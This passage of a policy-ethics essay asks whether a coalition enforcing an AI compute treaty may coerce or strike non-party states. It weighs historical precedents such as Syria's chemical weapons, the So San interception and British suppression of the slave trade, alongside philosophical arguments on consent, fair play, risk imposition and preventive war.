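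Obama nevertheless appealed to the convention when reporters in Stockholm asked about the "red line" he had drawn against chemical weapons. He answered that the world had drawn it when governments representing 98 percent of humanity adopted a treaty against them. A coalition enforcing a nearly universal compute treaty would want to make a similar argument. But Obama was talking about the convention's ban on use, which Syria already had a duty to respect, and he didn't offer the treaty as a legal basis for bombing. Britain published a different justification, humanitarian intervention, and the House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against military action the same day.

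Obama had asked Congress to approve strikes on Syria and might have lost the vote. Russia then proposed that Syria surrender its chemical weapons. Syria applied to join the Chemical Weapons Convention on September 14, 2013, and two weeks later the Security Council unanimously ordered it to cooperate with the convention's inspectors. By June 2014, ships had carried away the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals Syria had declared.

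The threat of force thus brought Syria, a non-party, under a treaty's full rules within weeks. If the threat was unlawful, Syria's consent may have been invalid, but Syria never made that argument, and the Council's order would have bound it anyway. After Syria joined, inspectors blamed its forces for further chemical attacks, and the United States bombed Syria over such attacks in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018.

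The Syrian case would support threatening a state outside an AI treaty if its AI systems had already killed people abroad. Training a model above a certain number of FLOP is more like possessing chemical weapons than using them, and nobody threatened Syria during the decades when it only possessed them.

### The *So San*

A coalition might prefer to stop AI chips on their way to a holdout rather than bomb them after they arrive. The United States tried something similar with missiles in December 2002. *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (Ahlström 2005) describes how the Spanish frigate *Navarra* stopped the *So San*, a freighter registered in Cambodia, in the Arabian Sea. The boarding party found 15 North Korean ballistic missiles under sacks of cement. Spain handed the ship to the United States, and Yemen protested that it had bought the missiles and wanted them.

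Two days after the interception, the United States let the ship continue to Yemen with its cargo. A White House spokesman said there was authority to stop and search the ship, but "no clear authority to seize the shipment." North Korea called the boarding piracy and demanded compensation.

North Korea, which sold the missiles, and Yemen, which bought them, had broken no rule. The Los Angeles Times (2002) pointed to the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among supplier countries, but neither country belonged to it. The Carnegie Endowment (2002) noted that no treaty banned missile sales and that the United States sold such missiles itself. A state at war may seize some cargoes bound for its enemy, but ASIL's *Boarding of North Korean Vessel on the High Seas* explains that neither the United States nor Spain was at war with any country involved.

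The United States gave up the missiles even though it had complete physical control of them on the seized ship. Law alone did not decide the outcome, because Washington also wanted Yemen's help against al-Qaeda. Still, the government chose to explain this embarrassing decision by saying it lacked legal authority.

President George W. Bush responded in May 2003 with the Proliferation Security Initiative, a partnership for intercepting dangerous cargo. As Ahlström shows, its members said they would act consistently with existing law, and they sought agreements with other countries to board ships flying those countries' flags. The United States signed such agreements in 2004 with Liberia and Panama, which register many of the world's merchant ships. In 2006 the Security Council banned North Korea from exporting missiles, so a similar shipment would be illegal today.

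In 2002, the United States released a shipment of North Korean missiles bound for Yemen because it had no clear legal authority to seize it. Members of a compute treaty would face the same problem if one holdout shipped AI chips to another. MIRI's draft treaty authorizes "interdiction or seizure" of chip clusters, but the two holdouts could argue, as Yemen did, that the sale was legal. The members could still get permission to intercept the ship from the country whose flag it flew.

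### Britain and the slave trade

In 1807, Britain banned its subjects from trading in slaves. During the Napoleonic Wars, its navy also caught foreign slave ships, using the right of a country at war to search neutral vessels. That right ended with the peace of 1815, and most slave traders were then subjects of countries that had not agreed to British searches.

In March 1816 a British vessel captured a French slave ship, *Le Louis*, off West Africa after a fight, and a British court in Sierra Leone condemned it. The owners appealed, and their lawyer, Stephen Lushington, argued that the navy's men had themselves behaved like pirates, according to Securing Europe, a Dutch history project. The judge, Sir William Scott, reversed the sentence even though he was an avowed abolitionist. He held in *Le Louis* (High Court of Admiralty, 1817) that no British statute contrary to the law of nations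 can affect the rights of foreigners.

Scott accepted that the slave trade was evil. But he held that states were equal on the high seas, that international custom did not yet forbid the trade, and that in peacetime no navy could search another country's ships without a treaty, except to catch pirates. He thought it wrong to free Africa by trampling on the independence of other states. US Chief Justice John Marshall reached a similar conclusion in the *Antelope* case of 1825, reasoning that no nation can impose a rule on another because nations are equal.

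So Britain negotiated for consent and sometimes paid for it. In treaties of 1817, Spain and Portugal agreed to mutual ship searches and to courts with judges from both sides, and Britain paid Spain £400,000. The Netherlands followed in 1818 and newly independent Brazil in 1826. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), a history of humanitarian intervention, describes a network that eventually spanned Europe, the Americas, the Arab world and Africa and could be backed by force. The mixed courts heard more than 600 cases and freed almost 80,000 people. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, argues that these treaties and the courts that enforced them were central to ending the trade.

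### Portugal, Brazil and Lagos

Portugal's treaties with Britain left gaps that slave traders used, and talks on a stricter treaty failed. In August 1839 Parliament authorized the navy to seize Portuguese slave ships and take them before British courts. The House of Lords had rejected the first version of the bill after the Duke of Wellington opposed it. Foreign Secretary Lord Palmerston defended the measure by saying Portugal had broken its promises to end the trade. Portugal protested, but in 1842 it signed a treaty with the terms Britain wanted.

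In an 1826 treaty with Britain, Brazil agreed to ban the slave trade within a few years and to treat it as piracy. It passed a law in 1831 but barely enforced it. When Britain's right to search Brazilian ships expired in 1845, Brazil declined to renew it. Parliament then passed the Aberdeen Act, which let British courts condemn Brazilian slave ships on the theory that the 1826 treaty had already made their crews pirates. Brazil answered that it had never agreed to let foreign courts judge its subjects. The act did little at first, and by British estimates Brazil's imports of enslaved Africans rose from about 19,000 in 1845 to 60,000 in 1848.

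In June 1850 British warships began entering Brazilian harbours to suppress the slave trade. At Paranaguá, HMS *Cormorant* seized several ships and exchanged fire with a fort, and a British sailor died. Brazil's parliament passed a much stronger law against the trade that September, and this time the government enforced it. The number of enslaved Africans brought to Brazil fell to about 3,000 in 1851 and under 1,000 in 1852.

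British force clearly contributed to this collapse, but historians disagree about how much. Brazil's leaders also feared slave revolts and wanted British goodwill in a conflict with Argentina. Demand for slaves was weak because planters had bought so many in the preceding years, and many planters owed money to the traders. Brazil's government was easier to coerce because it had some reasons of its own to give way.

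Both countries had promised to end the trade, so neither was a complete outsider. Britain used those promises to justify enforcement that the two countries had refused. Their position was closer to that of a state that had left a compute treaty, or a party that blocked inspections, than to that of a state that never joined.

Lagos, in what is now Nigeria, is a clearer case of force against an outsider. Its ruler, Kosoko, refused to sign an anti-slave-trade treaty in November 1851. British forces drove him out the next month and restored his exiled rival, Akitoye, who signed it on January 1, 1852. Britain annexed Lagos nine years later. British lawyers at the time did not treat African kingdoms as equal to European states, so few thought the attack needed the kind of justification Scott had demanded on behalf of France.

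The strongest states were safe from this treatment. France agreed to limited searches in the 1830s but withdrew its consent in 1845. The United States refused to allow searches until 1862, and slave traders of many nationalities flew its flag for protection. When British ships stopped American vessels near Cuba in 1858, the US government protested and Britain gave up its claim to search them in peacetime.

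### What the campaign cost

From 1808 to the 1860s, the Royal Navy captured about 1,600 slave ships and freed some 150,000 people. Traders still carried roughly three million Africans across the Atlantic in that period, around twenty for every person freed. The patrols also made the trade riskier and more expensive, which probably prevented some voyages.

Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that Britain's sixty-year effort against the slave trade led to about 5,000 British deaths and cost nearly 2 percent of national income a year, including lost trade and higher sugar prices as well as naval spending. Members of Parliament tried several times to end the patrols. In March 1850, three months before the operations in Brazil, one attempt failed by 78 votes. Gwee and Tan's study of such votes, described in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery*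 (2025), found that moral opposition to the slave trade explained support for the patrols better than any other factor.

This is good evidence that states sometimes enforce moral rules abroad even when they don't profit. But the annexation of Lagos suggests that Britain's judgment was not always disinterested. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* treats Britain's campaign as a partly mythologized precedent and concludes that liberal governments should use force sparingly.

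### Using these precedents for AI

Supporters of enforcement can fairly say that the nuclear cases are weak evidence against it. Governments that could have attacked India or Pakistan had political reasons not to, and other states could tolerate the danger of one more nuclear-armed state. States might behave differently if a single superintelligence would kill everyone. Supporters can also point out that Scott's ruling protected the slave trade, which nearly everyone now considers a crime, and that pressure on Brazil ended the trade there within months, after decades of diplomacy had failed.

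But a legal precedent requires states to claim a right and others to accept it, and the attackers avoided claiming that a treaty lets its members bomb outsiders. They relied on self-defence or on the Security Council, except in 2007, when Israel gave no legal ground. The *So San* case is harder for supporters to answer, because the United States admitted that it lacked the authority.

The United States has also used force on weak evidence. It bombed a factory in Sudan based on a disputed soil sample, and went to war in Iraq over weapons that did not exist. Judging whether a foreign computer cluster is being used to develop superintelligence would be at least as hard as identifying a chemical weapons plant, and MIRI's draft leaves that judgment to a single member.

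Force can also disrupt the inspections a treaty depends on. After the strikes of June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency. By September 2026 the agency still could not verify the state of the bombed facilities or the material in them. Its board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, but the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China oppose action, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). A compute coalition that bombed a data center might similarly lose track of the surviving chips and any copies of the model.

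The slave trade differs from AI training in ways that mostly weaken the case for strikes. Its victims were already suffering, so nobody had to forecast the harm. British crews could open a ship's hold and see the people inside. They also worked mainly at sea, where they could release the captives and keep the ship, whereas a data center normally stands on a state's own land. Parliament passed its Acts of 1839 and 1845 when international law still allowed states to go to war, a freedom the UN Charter has since removed.

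The nuclear analogy has a different weakness. In *Proving the Negative*, a study of what arms control can teach about monitoring AI, Daley (2026) observes that some nuclear agreements worked because both sides accepted that they were vulnerable to each other. A country that expected winning the AI race to give it a lasting monopoly would have no such reason for restraint. Voluntary limits would then be less likely to hold, which supporters of force could cite in their favor. But a strike would threaten something such a holdout valued enormously, so it would have more reason to hide its chips or fight back than Brazil had to protect its slave traders.

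Britain could also tolerate partial success for a long time. Its patrols missed most of the slave ships, but each capture still freed the people on board. A compute coalition that believed MIRI's account of the danger could not accept a similar rate of failure, because one missed training run might cause the disaster.

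## Does a state's refusal to join give it a moral claim to be left alone?

In 1817 France had a legal right to refuse British searches of its ships, but few people now think French slave traders had a moral claim to be left alone. A state can have a legal right to refuse something and still do wrong by refusing it. Whether a state that refuses to join a compute treaty deserves its legal protection depends on why a state's consent matters morally, and on whether the state owes people abroad something it never agreed to.

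### What consent protects

Pavel (2025), in *The ethics of state consent to international law*, argues that a state's independence matters because it lets citizens govern themselves and protects their rights and interests. A state is not a person, and its freedom is not valuable in itself. If foreign governments imposed a treaty on Kenya, they would replace rules that Kenyans can change at an election with ones they cannot change.

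Pavel cites the lawyer Samantha Besson, who argues that requiring consent also helps small states resist domination by large ones. The United States and China would run the council in MIRI's draft treaty, so the power to refuse would be most other governments' main way to get better terms.

Giving every state an equal vote would not solve this problem, because some states have much more at stake than others. A majority with no AI industry could vote to shut down another state's. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, sees an advantage in leaving states morally free to choose which agreements they enter, because a country with unusually high stakes can then refuse.

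But many governments do not represent their citizens, so it is not obvious why foreigners should respect their refusals. The American philosopher Michael Walzer faced this objection after his 1977 book on just war. His reply, *The Moral Standing of States* (1980), argues that foreigners know too little about another country's history and loyalties to judge whether its people accept their government. They must therefore presume a "fit" between people and government, and expect citizens to resist an invasion. Walzer left the decision to rebel against a tyrant to the citizens themselves. He allowed foreign intervention when a subject nation is in revolt, when another power has already intervened in a civil war, and when a government massacres, enslaves or expels its people.

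None of these exceptions covers a training run. But Walzer was writing about how a people is ruled, and a dangerous AI could kill people who have no part in the holdout's politics. Foreigners may also understand a country's computer chips quite well even if they understand little about its loyalties. His argument gives them a strong reason not to overthrow a government because of its AI policy, but it doesn't require them to ignore the danger a data center might pose to them.

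The philosopher John Rawls gave a further reason to respect refusal. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he argued that liberal societies should treat some non-liberal ones as equals, provided they are peaceful, respect basic human rights and consult their members. He had argued earlier that reasonable people often disagree because evidence is complex and their experiences lead them to weigh it differently. He was thinking mainly of religion and morality, but this seems true of AI risk too. A country where many children die of treatable diseases might accept a small danger for faster medical research, and a richer country might not, without either being irrational.

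However, the poorer country would also be accepting the danger for everyone else. Pavel similarly argues that states should not usually force a rule on another state for its own good, but that this principle doesn't protect conduct that harms outsiders.

Letting each government rely on its own judgment also favors the most optimistic one. If nine out of ten governments think a kind of training run is too dangerous, the tenth can still go ahead. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 article. A holdout therefore has some reason to doubt its judgment when nearly every other government disagrees. But treaty members should doubt theirs too. MIRI's draft allows a single member to strike, so the most frightened government could act even if the others thought the run was safe.

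### Does the holdout owe others for their restraint?

Treaty members might argue that a holdout is taking advantage of them, because it enjoys the safety they create by giving up large training runs while it trains whatever it likes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* traces this kind of argument back to Socrates, who suggested that he would be free-riding on his fellow citizens if he disregarded his sentence. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave it its modern form in 1955, arguing that people who limit their own freedom under shared rules have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. Rawls developed the idea in 1964 as a duty of fair play.

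Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, gave a counterexample in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Your neighbors start broadcasting music and news over a public address system, and they assign each adult in the neighborhood one day a year to run it. You have sometimes opened your window to listen by the time your turn arrives. Nozick thought you had no duty to give up your day, because people cannot put you under an obligation by giving you benefits you never asked for. A holdout is in a similar position, because it cannot refuse the safety that other countries' restraint provides.

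George Klosko, an American political theorist, replies that some benefits are so important that we can presume everyone wants them. His usual example is national defence, and protection from human extinction would surely qualify. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* describes the objection that the duty then seems to come from the importance of the goods rather than from anyone's enjoyment of them, so fair play may no longer explain it. A holdout could also deny that it benefited at all, if it thought the training runs that others gave up would have been harmless.

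Other defenders of fair play say the duty binds only those who willingly accept the benefits. Lefkowitz applies this version to states in *The Principle of Fairness and States’ Duty to Obey International Law* (2011), arguing that states can accept the benefits of international law and that only those that do have a fair-play duty to obey it. By this test, a non-party that chose to use AI services from treaty members might owe them something in return, but one that only benefited from a safer world would not. The draft by Scher and colleagues offers non-parties few benefits that they could choose to accept.

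The argument is stronger against a holdout that enters the race because others have stopped. If it hires researchers who lost their jobs under the treaty and tries to overtake countries that are keeping their promises, it is deliberately exploiting their restraint, which Nozick's reluctant neighbor did not do. The treaty members would then have a serious complaint of unfairness, but only if their own rules were fair to outsiders. They would have no such complaint against a country that wanted to train the same model before the treaty and would have done so anyway.

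### A duty to support just institutions

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls relied more on a natural duty, which people have whether or not they have promised anything or accepted any benefit. He thought everyone must support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them, and must help create new ones if doing so would not burden them much.

Immanuel Kant argued that people who cannot avoid living side by side must accept common laws. Pavel explains Kant's reasoning through three problems that arise without such laws: people disagree about where their rights end, nobody has the authority to impose an answer, and nobody can be sure that others will keep to the limits. The same problems arise with AI. Two governments could agree that nobody should endanger other countries, but disagree about which training runs do. Neither could rightfully settle the question for the other,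 and neither would want to stop alone. A treaty with inspectors could address all three problems, so governments seem to have a duty to help create some such arrangement.

A natural duty of justice may require states to support just institutions, but it is harder to show that a holdout must obey a particular treaty. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, questions what it means for an institution to "apply to" someone. He imagines an institute that is set up to help philosophers, runs on just rules, and asks a philosopher who never joined to pay dues. She may have good reason to wish the institute well, but it can't gain authority over her by sending her a bill. Treaty members likewise can't gain authority over a holdout just by writing rules that mention non-parties. Another group of states could write an equally just treaty with a higher compute limit and stricter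 inspections, and the natural duty of justice would not determine which one the holdout must follow.

In a 1993 article, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replied that some institutions do a job that needs everyone's cooperation. Two rival courts that both claimed the final say over the same land would defeat the purpose of having a court. If a just institution already settles such disputes effectively, the people in those disputes have good reason to accept it, and everyone else should at least not undermine it. A compute treaty would be more like a court than like the philosophers' institute, since a single uncontrolled superintelligence could endanger every country.

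Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, wanted to replace consent as the basis of international law. In *A New Philosophy for International Law*, a 2011 lecture, he pointed out that consent can't be the ultimate source of obligation, because some deeper principle must explain why promises bind. He also argued that the system of separate states protects each government's power but makes shared problems such as climate change nearly impossible to solve. A government that claims a moral right to rule should therefore help to repair the system. Svantesson, in *A Reply to a Reply*, quotes Dworkin's principle for choosing a repair. If many states with a large combined population adopt a code of practice, other states have at least a prima facie duty to join it, provided that wider adoption would make the states and the international order more legitimate.

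This would answer Simmons quite well, because a treaty that most of the world had joined would stand out from its rivals. A reviewer for Jotwell objects that Dworkin never justifies the duty to improve a government's legitimacy. The proviso is also a problem for MIRI's draft, because a council of two powerful states, each with a veto, might make the world safer without making the international order more legitimate.

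Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that individuals may force each other out of a lawless condition and into a common legal order, but that states may not, because they already have laws of their own. He proposed a voluntary federation instead. Pavel is less strict and suggests that states could decide some matters, such as the management of shared global resources, by majority or supermajority. But she thinks the rules must come from a process open to all states, and that no single state or small group may impose them. She would discount the objections of states that refuse to help make shared rules, or whose alternative has too little support to work. A government that boycotted negotiations among 180 others would then have a weak complaint about the result, much weaker than that of a government that received a finished text from Washington and Beijing.

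### Endangering people who never agreed

Fair play and natural duty are both grounds for saying that the treaty has some claim on the holdout. A simpler argument starts from the people the holdout endangers. The philosopher Ryan Doody considers whether everyone has a right not to be subjected to "a significant risk of grievous harm", and whether this right could justify pandemic lockdowns. One objection he discusses is that people who choose to go out have waived the right. This objection doesn't apply to people in other countries when a holdout starts a training run, because they have made no such choice. The holdout's government cannot accept the danger on their behalf, even if it might be able to do so for its own citizens.

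If a training run puts foreigners in grave danger, the government that allows it wrongs them, just as much as it would have before the treaty existed. The treaty states a duty that governments already had, much as a law against murder states a duty not to kill. Refusing to sign therefore does not remove the duty, though the run is wrong because of the danger and not because of the refusal.

The same reasoning applies to treaty members. An equally dangerous run would be just as wrong in a member country, even if the treaty's council approved it. Governments that let companies conduct such runs before the treaty would already have wronged everyone else. The number of members doesn't strengthen their complaint either, since one endangered country would have the same complaint as 190.

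The argument must say how much risk is too much. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, quotes Nozick, who asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights can be and still violate them. If every chance counted, nobody could drive a car or run a power station. In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016), Sune Holm discusses two solutions: counting only risks above some threshold as rights violations, or allowing people to impose smaller risks if they pay compensation. He finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that a right against having risks imposed on us seems indefensible without a good account of the threshold.

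Existing safety rules give a rough idea of what risks people will tolerate. Britain's safety regulator treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year as about the most that an industrial site should impose on the public. A single training run with a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone would expose each person alive to ten times that. If that estimate were right, the run would be plainly wrong. But it would be hard to object to a run with a one in a billion chance, and nobody knows how to tell which kind a given run is. Experts have estimated the danger from future AI, but not for a run of a particular size.

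Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, suggests that we can judge a risk by its probability or by how far events would have to depart from their normal course before someone was hurt. MIRI believes that human extinction is the normal result of building a superintelligence with present methods, so on its view building one would be deeply wrong by either measure. It does not claim this about every run that exceeds its limit, and many such runs have already taken place without disaster.

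### A medical model at twice the limit

Suppose a country that never joined the treaty trains a model on protein structures, chest scans and patient records to find drugs for resistant tuberculosis. The run takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the limit in MIRI's draft. Such a run is realistic, since the American company EvolutionaryScale reported in 2024 that it had trained ESM3, a model of proteins, with slightly more than 10^24 FLOP. Suppose also that the country tells other governments about the run, keeps the computers off the internet and lets foreign scientists test the model.

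Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a member could ask to run a medical project above the compute limit. The technical body may authorize such projects if it supervises them, though either the United States or China can veto this. The draft gives a non-party no way to apply. A non-party could therefore risk an attack for running the same code on the same chips as a member that had permission.

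Members could answer that supervision makes the first run safer. That is a good argument that the non-party needs competent supervision, but it doesn't show that the coalition has to provide it.

The amount of computation is a weak indicator of how dangerous this model is. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and they accept that governments cannot stop people from using those whose files are already public. They cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, and at that rate less than eight months of better methods has the same effect as doubling the computation. A country using year-old methods could exceed the limit and still get a weaker model than a member that stayed within it.

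The limit of 10^24 FLOP is only a guess at what is safe, and no natural duty specifies it, but a guess can sometimes bind people. Drivers have a duty not to endanger pedestrians, and a town can make that vague duty precise by setting a speed limit of 50 kilometers an hour. Drivers should usually obey the limit even if they think they could safely go faster, because many of them are wrong about that and the police need something they can measure. Thomas Aquinas argued similarly in the thirteenth century that reason shows wrongdoers should be punished, but human law has to settle how.

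A common limit can also control risks that add up. If 100 countries each carried out one run with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, and the chances were independent, the total risk would be about 1 percent. Each government could find its own risk acceptable even if they all found the total unacceptable. This seems to be the best moral argument for holding the tuberculosis project to the limit.

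But a town council has authority over its roads, while the coalition has not yet shown that it has any over the non-party. In a chapter summarized in *Publications in Philosophy of International Law*, Lefkowitz proposes a test that does not rely on consent. A state has a moral duty to obey international law if it will do more to achieve justice by following the law than by following its own judgment. A government with no AI experts, or one that badly wanted to win a race, might well do better by accepting the limit, but a government with a narrow medical model and independent testers might not. If it obeyed, many patients could die without anyone else becoming noticeably safer.

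The non-party still owes other countries the low risk that the FLOP limit was meant to provide, and some way to check it. It could meet that duty by opening the project to inspectors, publishing the safety tests and being ready to shut the model down. It would also have to show that the model really is medical, because a general chatbot that answers health questions could have many other abilities. Even a protein model might help someone design a dangerous virus, a risk that a FLOP limit doesn't measure. If the government refused all outside scrutiny, other countries would have little except the size of the training run to judge the project by, and the government could hardly complain if they suspected the worst. But if it gave them good evidence of safety, I see no natural duty for it to stay within a limit that other states chose.

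### What those who forbid a risk owe

Nozick thought that people who forbid a risky activity may owe compensation to those they stop. His example was a ban on driving by people with epilepsy. A particular driver might never hurt anyone, but the ban makes everyone else safer and leaves that driver worse off than other people. Nozick concluded that those who impose the ban must compensate the driver for this disadvantage, for example by paying for taxis, minus what the driver would have spent on a car.

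They would not owe compensation for every ban. Nozick thought people could forbid someone to play Russian roulette on others without compensating them, because this is not an ordinary activity and giving it up puts nobody at a disadvantage. A government that knowingly tried to build an uncontrollable superintelligence would have a similarly weak claim to compensation. The tuberculosis project is more like driving, since it has an ordinary and valuable purpose and might never harm anyone.

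If treaty members made the non-party give up the project, they could compensate it by training the model themselves under the medical exemption and sharing the results. They could also supply the drugs cheaply, let the country's scientists use supervised computers abroad, or pay for other tuberculosis treatment. The amount of compensation should depend on what the country loses compared with others. Members would not owe it the profits from a hypothetical AI boom, because they would have given up large training runs too. But members would still have supervised chips and AI services, and a non-party without them would be at a real disadvantage.

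MIRI's draft reserves that access for members. Its supporters could say that a holdout can end its disadvantage by joining, and that giving it access anyway would weaken its incentive to join. But on Nozick's principle, members owe the holdout compensation for forbidding the activity, whether or not that state accepts their treaty. Members could reasonably require inspections to make sure the holdout was not using their help for a dangerous project. Requiring it to accept every other rule in the treaty would be harder to justify.

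Compensation could also tempt governments to threaten training runs they don't want. Nozick discusses a neighbor who plans an ugly building only so that you will pay him not to build it. He thought such a neighbor deserved much less than one who wanted the building. Treaty members could refuse to compensate a government for giving up a project it had invented for bargaining, though they might find it hard to tell such projects from real ones.

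Some losses would be hard to compensate. A country that relied on foreign AI for its hospitals would have to worry that suppliers might cut it off during a dispute, and a country that wanted AI for its defence would worry even more. Long-term supply guarantees, a share in running the computers and a vote on the limits would reduce this dependence. The coalition would give up some control by offering them, but without them it would be asking the non-party to carry much of the burden of other people's safety.

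## What would make a coalition's use of force against a non-party legitimate?

A government that trains a dangerous model may wrong people in other countries, but who may stop it by force is a separate question. If a man stores explosives in his cellar, his neighbors have a serious complaint, but in most towns they have to call the police rather than attack his house. States have no equivalent police force. The Security Council comes closest, but a permanent member can veto action. A coalition that bombed a non-party's data center without the Council's approval would be acting as accuser, judge and enforcer, and nobody can measure the danger it would be judging.

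### Two governments do the same sum

The numbers in this example are invented. A catastrophe from a non-party's training run would kill all 8 billion people alive. A strike would have a 50 percent chance of permanently preventing the catastrophe, but also a 2 percent chance of causing a war that killed 1 billion.

The strike would cause an average of 20 million deaths, which is 2 percent of 1 billion. If *p* is the chance that the run leads to catastrophe, the strike would save an average of half of *p* times 8 billion lives, or 4 billion times *p*. The deaths caused equal the lives saved when *p* is 0.5 percent, and force looks justified when *p* is higher than that.

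A coalition that puts the chance at 10 percent expects a strike to save 400 million lives and lead to 20 million deaths. A target that puts it at 0.1 percent expects the same number of deaths but only 4 million lives saved. Both calculations are correct, and the two sides disagree only about the chance.

The other numbers are just as open to dispute. If the target had already copied its model to other sites, and a strike would therefore prevent the catastrophe only 5 percent of the time, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 5 percent. If the target also had nuclear weapons and the risk of war was 20 percent, the threshold would rise to 50 percent, and even the frightened coalition should hold back.

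A coalition could also easily use the wrong probability in this calculation, because *p* should measure only the risk from the run in question. Scher and colleagues quote Yoshua Bengio, who gave a 20 percent chance that AI turns out catastrophically, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has said 10 to 25 percent. Those estimates cover the future of AI as a whole. If a coalition put the overall risk at 10 percent and thought that one run contributed a hundredth of it, *p* should be 0.1 percent, the same as the target's figure.

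Near the threshold, most strikes would hit training runs that were never going to hurt anyone. Suppose a coalition attacked 200 runs, each with a 0.5 percent chance of causing human extinction. On average, one of them would have done so, and the coalition would have an even chance of stopping it, saving an expected 4 billion lives. The strikes would also be expected to start four wars and kill 4 billion people in total. Supporters of enforcement can reply that extinction is worse than four wars because it also prevents every later generation from existing. Perhaps it is, but counting future generations makes it even easier to justify a war on weak evidence.

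Pooling everyone's estimates doesn't remove the disagreement. If nine governments say 0.1 percent and one says 10 percent, the average is 1.09 percent, which favors a strike that nine of the ten oppose, while the median is 0.1 percent, which rules it out. Somebody has to choose the method, and governments could guess in advance which one would give the answer they want.

Independent reviewers could not discover the true value of *p* either. But they could check how many chips the target has, whether copies of the model exist, and what safety tests its developers ran, and they could assess how the target would probably retaliate. They would also have less to gain from the answer than the coalition's leading members, who might welcome the loss of a competitor, or the target, which wants to keep its model.

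### Preventive force under contract

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a procedure for this kind of dispute. They defined preventive force as military action against harm that is neither under way nor imminent. A strike on a training run fits that definition. They accepted that waiting can be dangerous. Britain and France had better reason to fear Germany in 1939 than in 1936, but by 1939 stopping it would require far greater sacrifices. Still, they thought preventive force could be justified only within an institution that holds governments accountable for their claims.

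Under their proposal, a state that wants to strike first makes a contract with a diverse group of other states. It presents its evidence to the Security Council and agrees that an impartial body will judge the action afterwards. If that body finds that the state made false claims or used disproportionate force, the state faces sanctions. Governments that opposed the strike must also answer for their statements, and they face penalties if the review goes against them. If the Council blocks the strike, the state can take its case to a coalition of democracies, which conducts its own reviews before and after any strike.

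A powerful state might lose the review and refuse to pay, so Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it deposit assets with a neutral holder before it acts. The United States and Iran used such an arrangement in 1981 to settle the hostage crisis. To stop a permanent member from vetoing the findings, they adapt an idea from the lawyer Thomas Franck and suggest that the Security Council agree beforehand to treat votes on the review as procedural, so that any nine of its 15 members could approve the findings.

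All this goes well beyond Article 51 of the UN Charter, which has the state using force report on itself. The Charter specifies no penalty for a bad report. Powerful states would have some incentive to accept the extra burden, because other countries may pay more of the cost of a war that the Security Council has approved. Other countries paid about 80 percent of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had approved, while the United States was paying more than 80 percent of the cost of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which it had not.

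For AI, the penalties would deter false alarms better than false reassurance, because if a government blocked a strike and an AI then killed everyone, nobody would be left to punish it. After a successful strike on a data center, reviewers could never see what the model would have become, whereas investigators in Iraq could look for stockpiles. The reviewers would have to check narrower claims, such as the number of chips, the size of the run, or the target's refusal of an inspection. The coalition would need to commit to such claims before it attacked, since otherwise it could always say afterwards that the danger had been real.

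By 2011, in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane had become skeptical of the democratic fallback, this time for humanitarian intervention. Democratic leaders answer to their own voters, so they may discount the harm an intervention does to foreigners. China and Russia would probably see a coalition of democracies as a military alliance against them, and the backlash could damage cooperation on trade or climate change. A compute coalition led by the United States and China would avoid that backlash. But it would not be a coalition of democracies, and China has no free press or independent courts to expose a false claim by its government.

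Buchanan and Keohane preferred agreements in which an elected government authorizes chosen partners to intervene on its territory, for instance if armed rebels overthrow it. A compute treaty could similarly let a government authorize its partners to disable a large data center if the government lost control of the site in a coup. However, they wanted legitimate governments to be able to revoke such authorizations at will, whereas MIRI's draft leaves a state open to attack even after it withdraws. A state that never joined also hasn't authorized any intervention.

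### Would good procedure be enough?

A fair procedure can still approve an unjust attack. The philosopher Steven Lee criticized Buchanan and Keohane's proposal on moral grounds in *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005). Other writers on preventive war have raised problems that no review board would solve.

In "Preventive War" (2004), the American legal philosopher David Luban argued that the main reason to forbid striking first is to prevent wars, and that respect for sovereignty matters less. A general permission to attack future threats would make wars too frequent and too routine, because any two rivals can find something to fear in each other. This objection applies even if a holdout's refusal to join the treaty deserves no respect.

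Luban allowed a narrow exception for serious threats from rogue states, meaning roughly militaristic states with a violent ideology, a record of acting on it and growing power to do harm. A country that trains a large model for its hospitals or its economy does not fit that description. The abstract of Luban (2016), a Russian translation of the article's central sections, also excludes threats whose gravity does not depend on the target's deliberate actions. This would seem to exclude an AI that escapes by accident.

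Treaty members could answer that starting the run is deliberate even if the escape is not, and that a government which continues after detailed warnings has made a choice. They could add that only a few facilities could carry out the most dangerous runs, so a rule limited to those would not make war routine. That second argument works for a very high compute limit but badly for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which a state with a few hundred good chips could exceed.

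In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan begins with an argument that helps the coalition. He points out that all defence is preventive, because nobody can defend against harm that has already happened. He imagines that you will soon be temporarily paralyzed, and that an enemy has written detailed plans to kill you while you are helpless. The police don't believe you, and only one hospital can keep you alive. Killing the enemy now seems permissible even though the attack is not imminent. Imminence may therefore matter mainly as evidence that harm is very likely.

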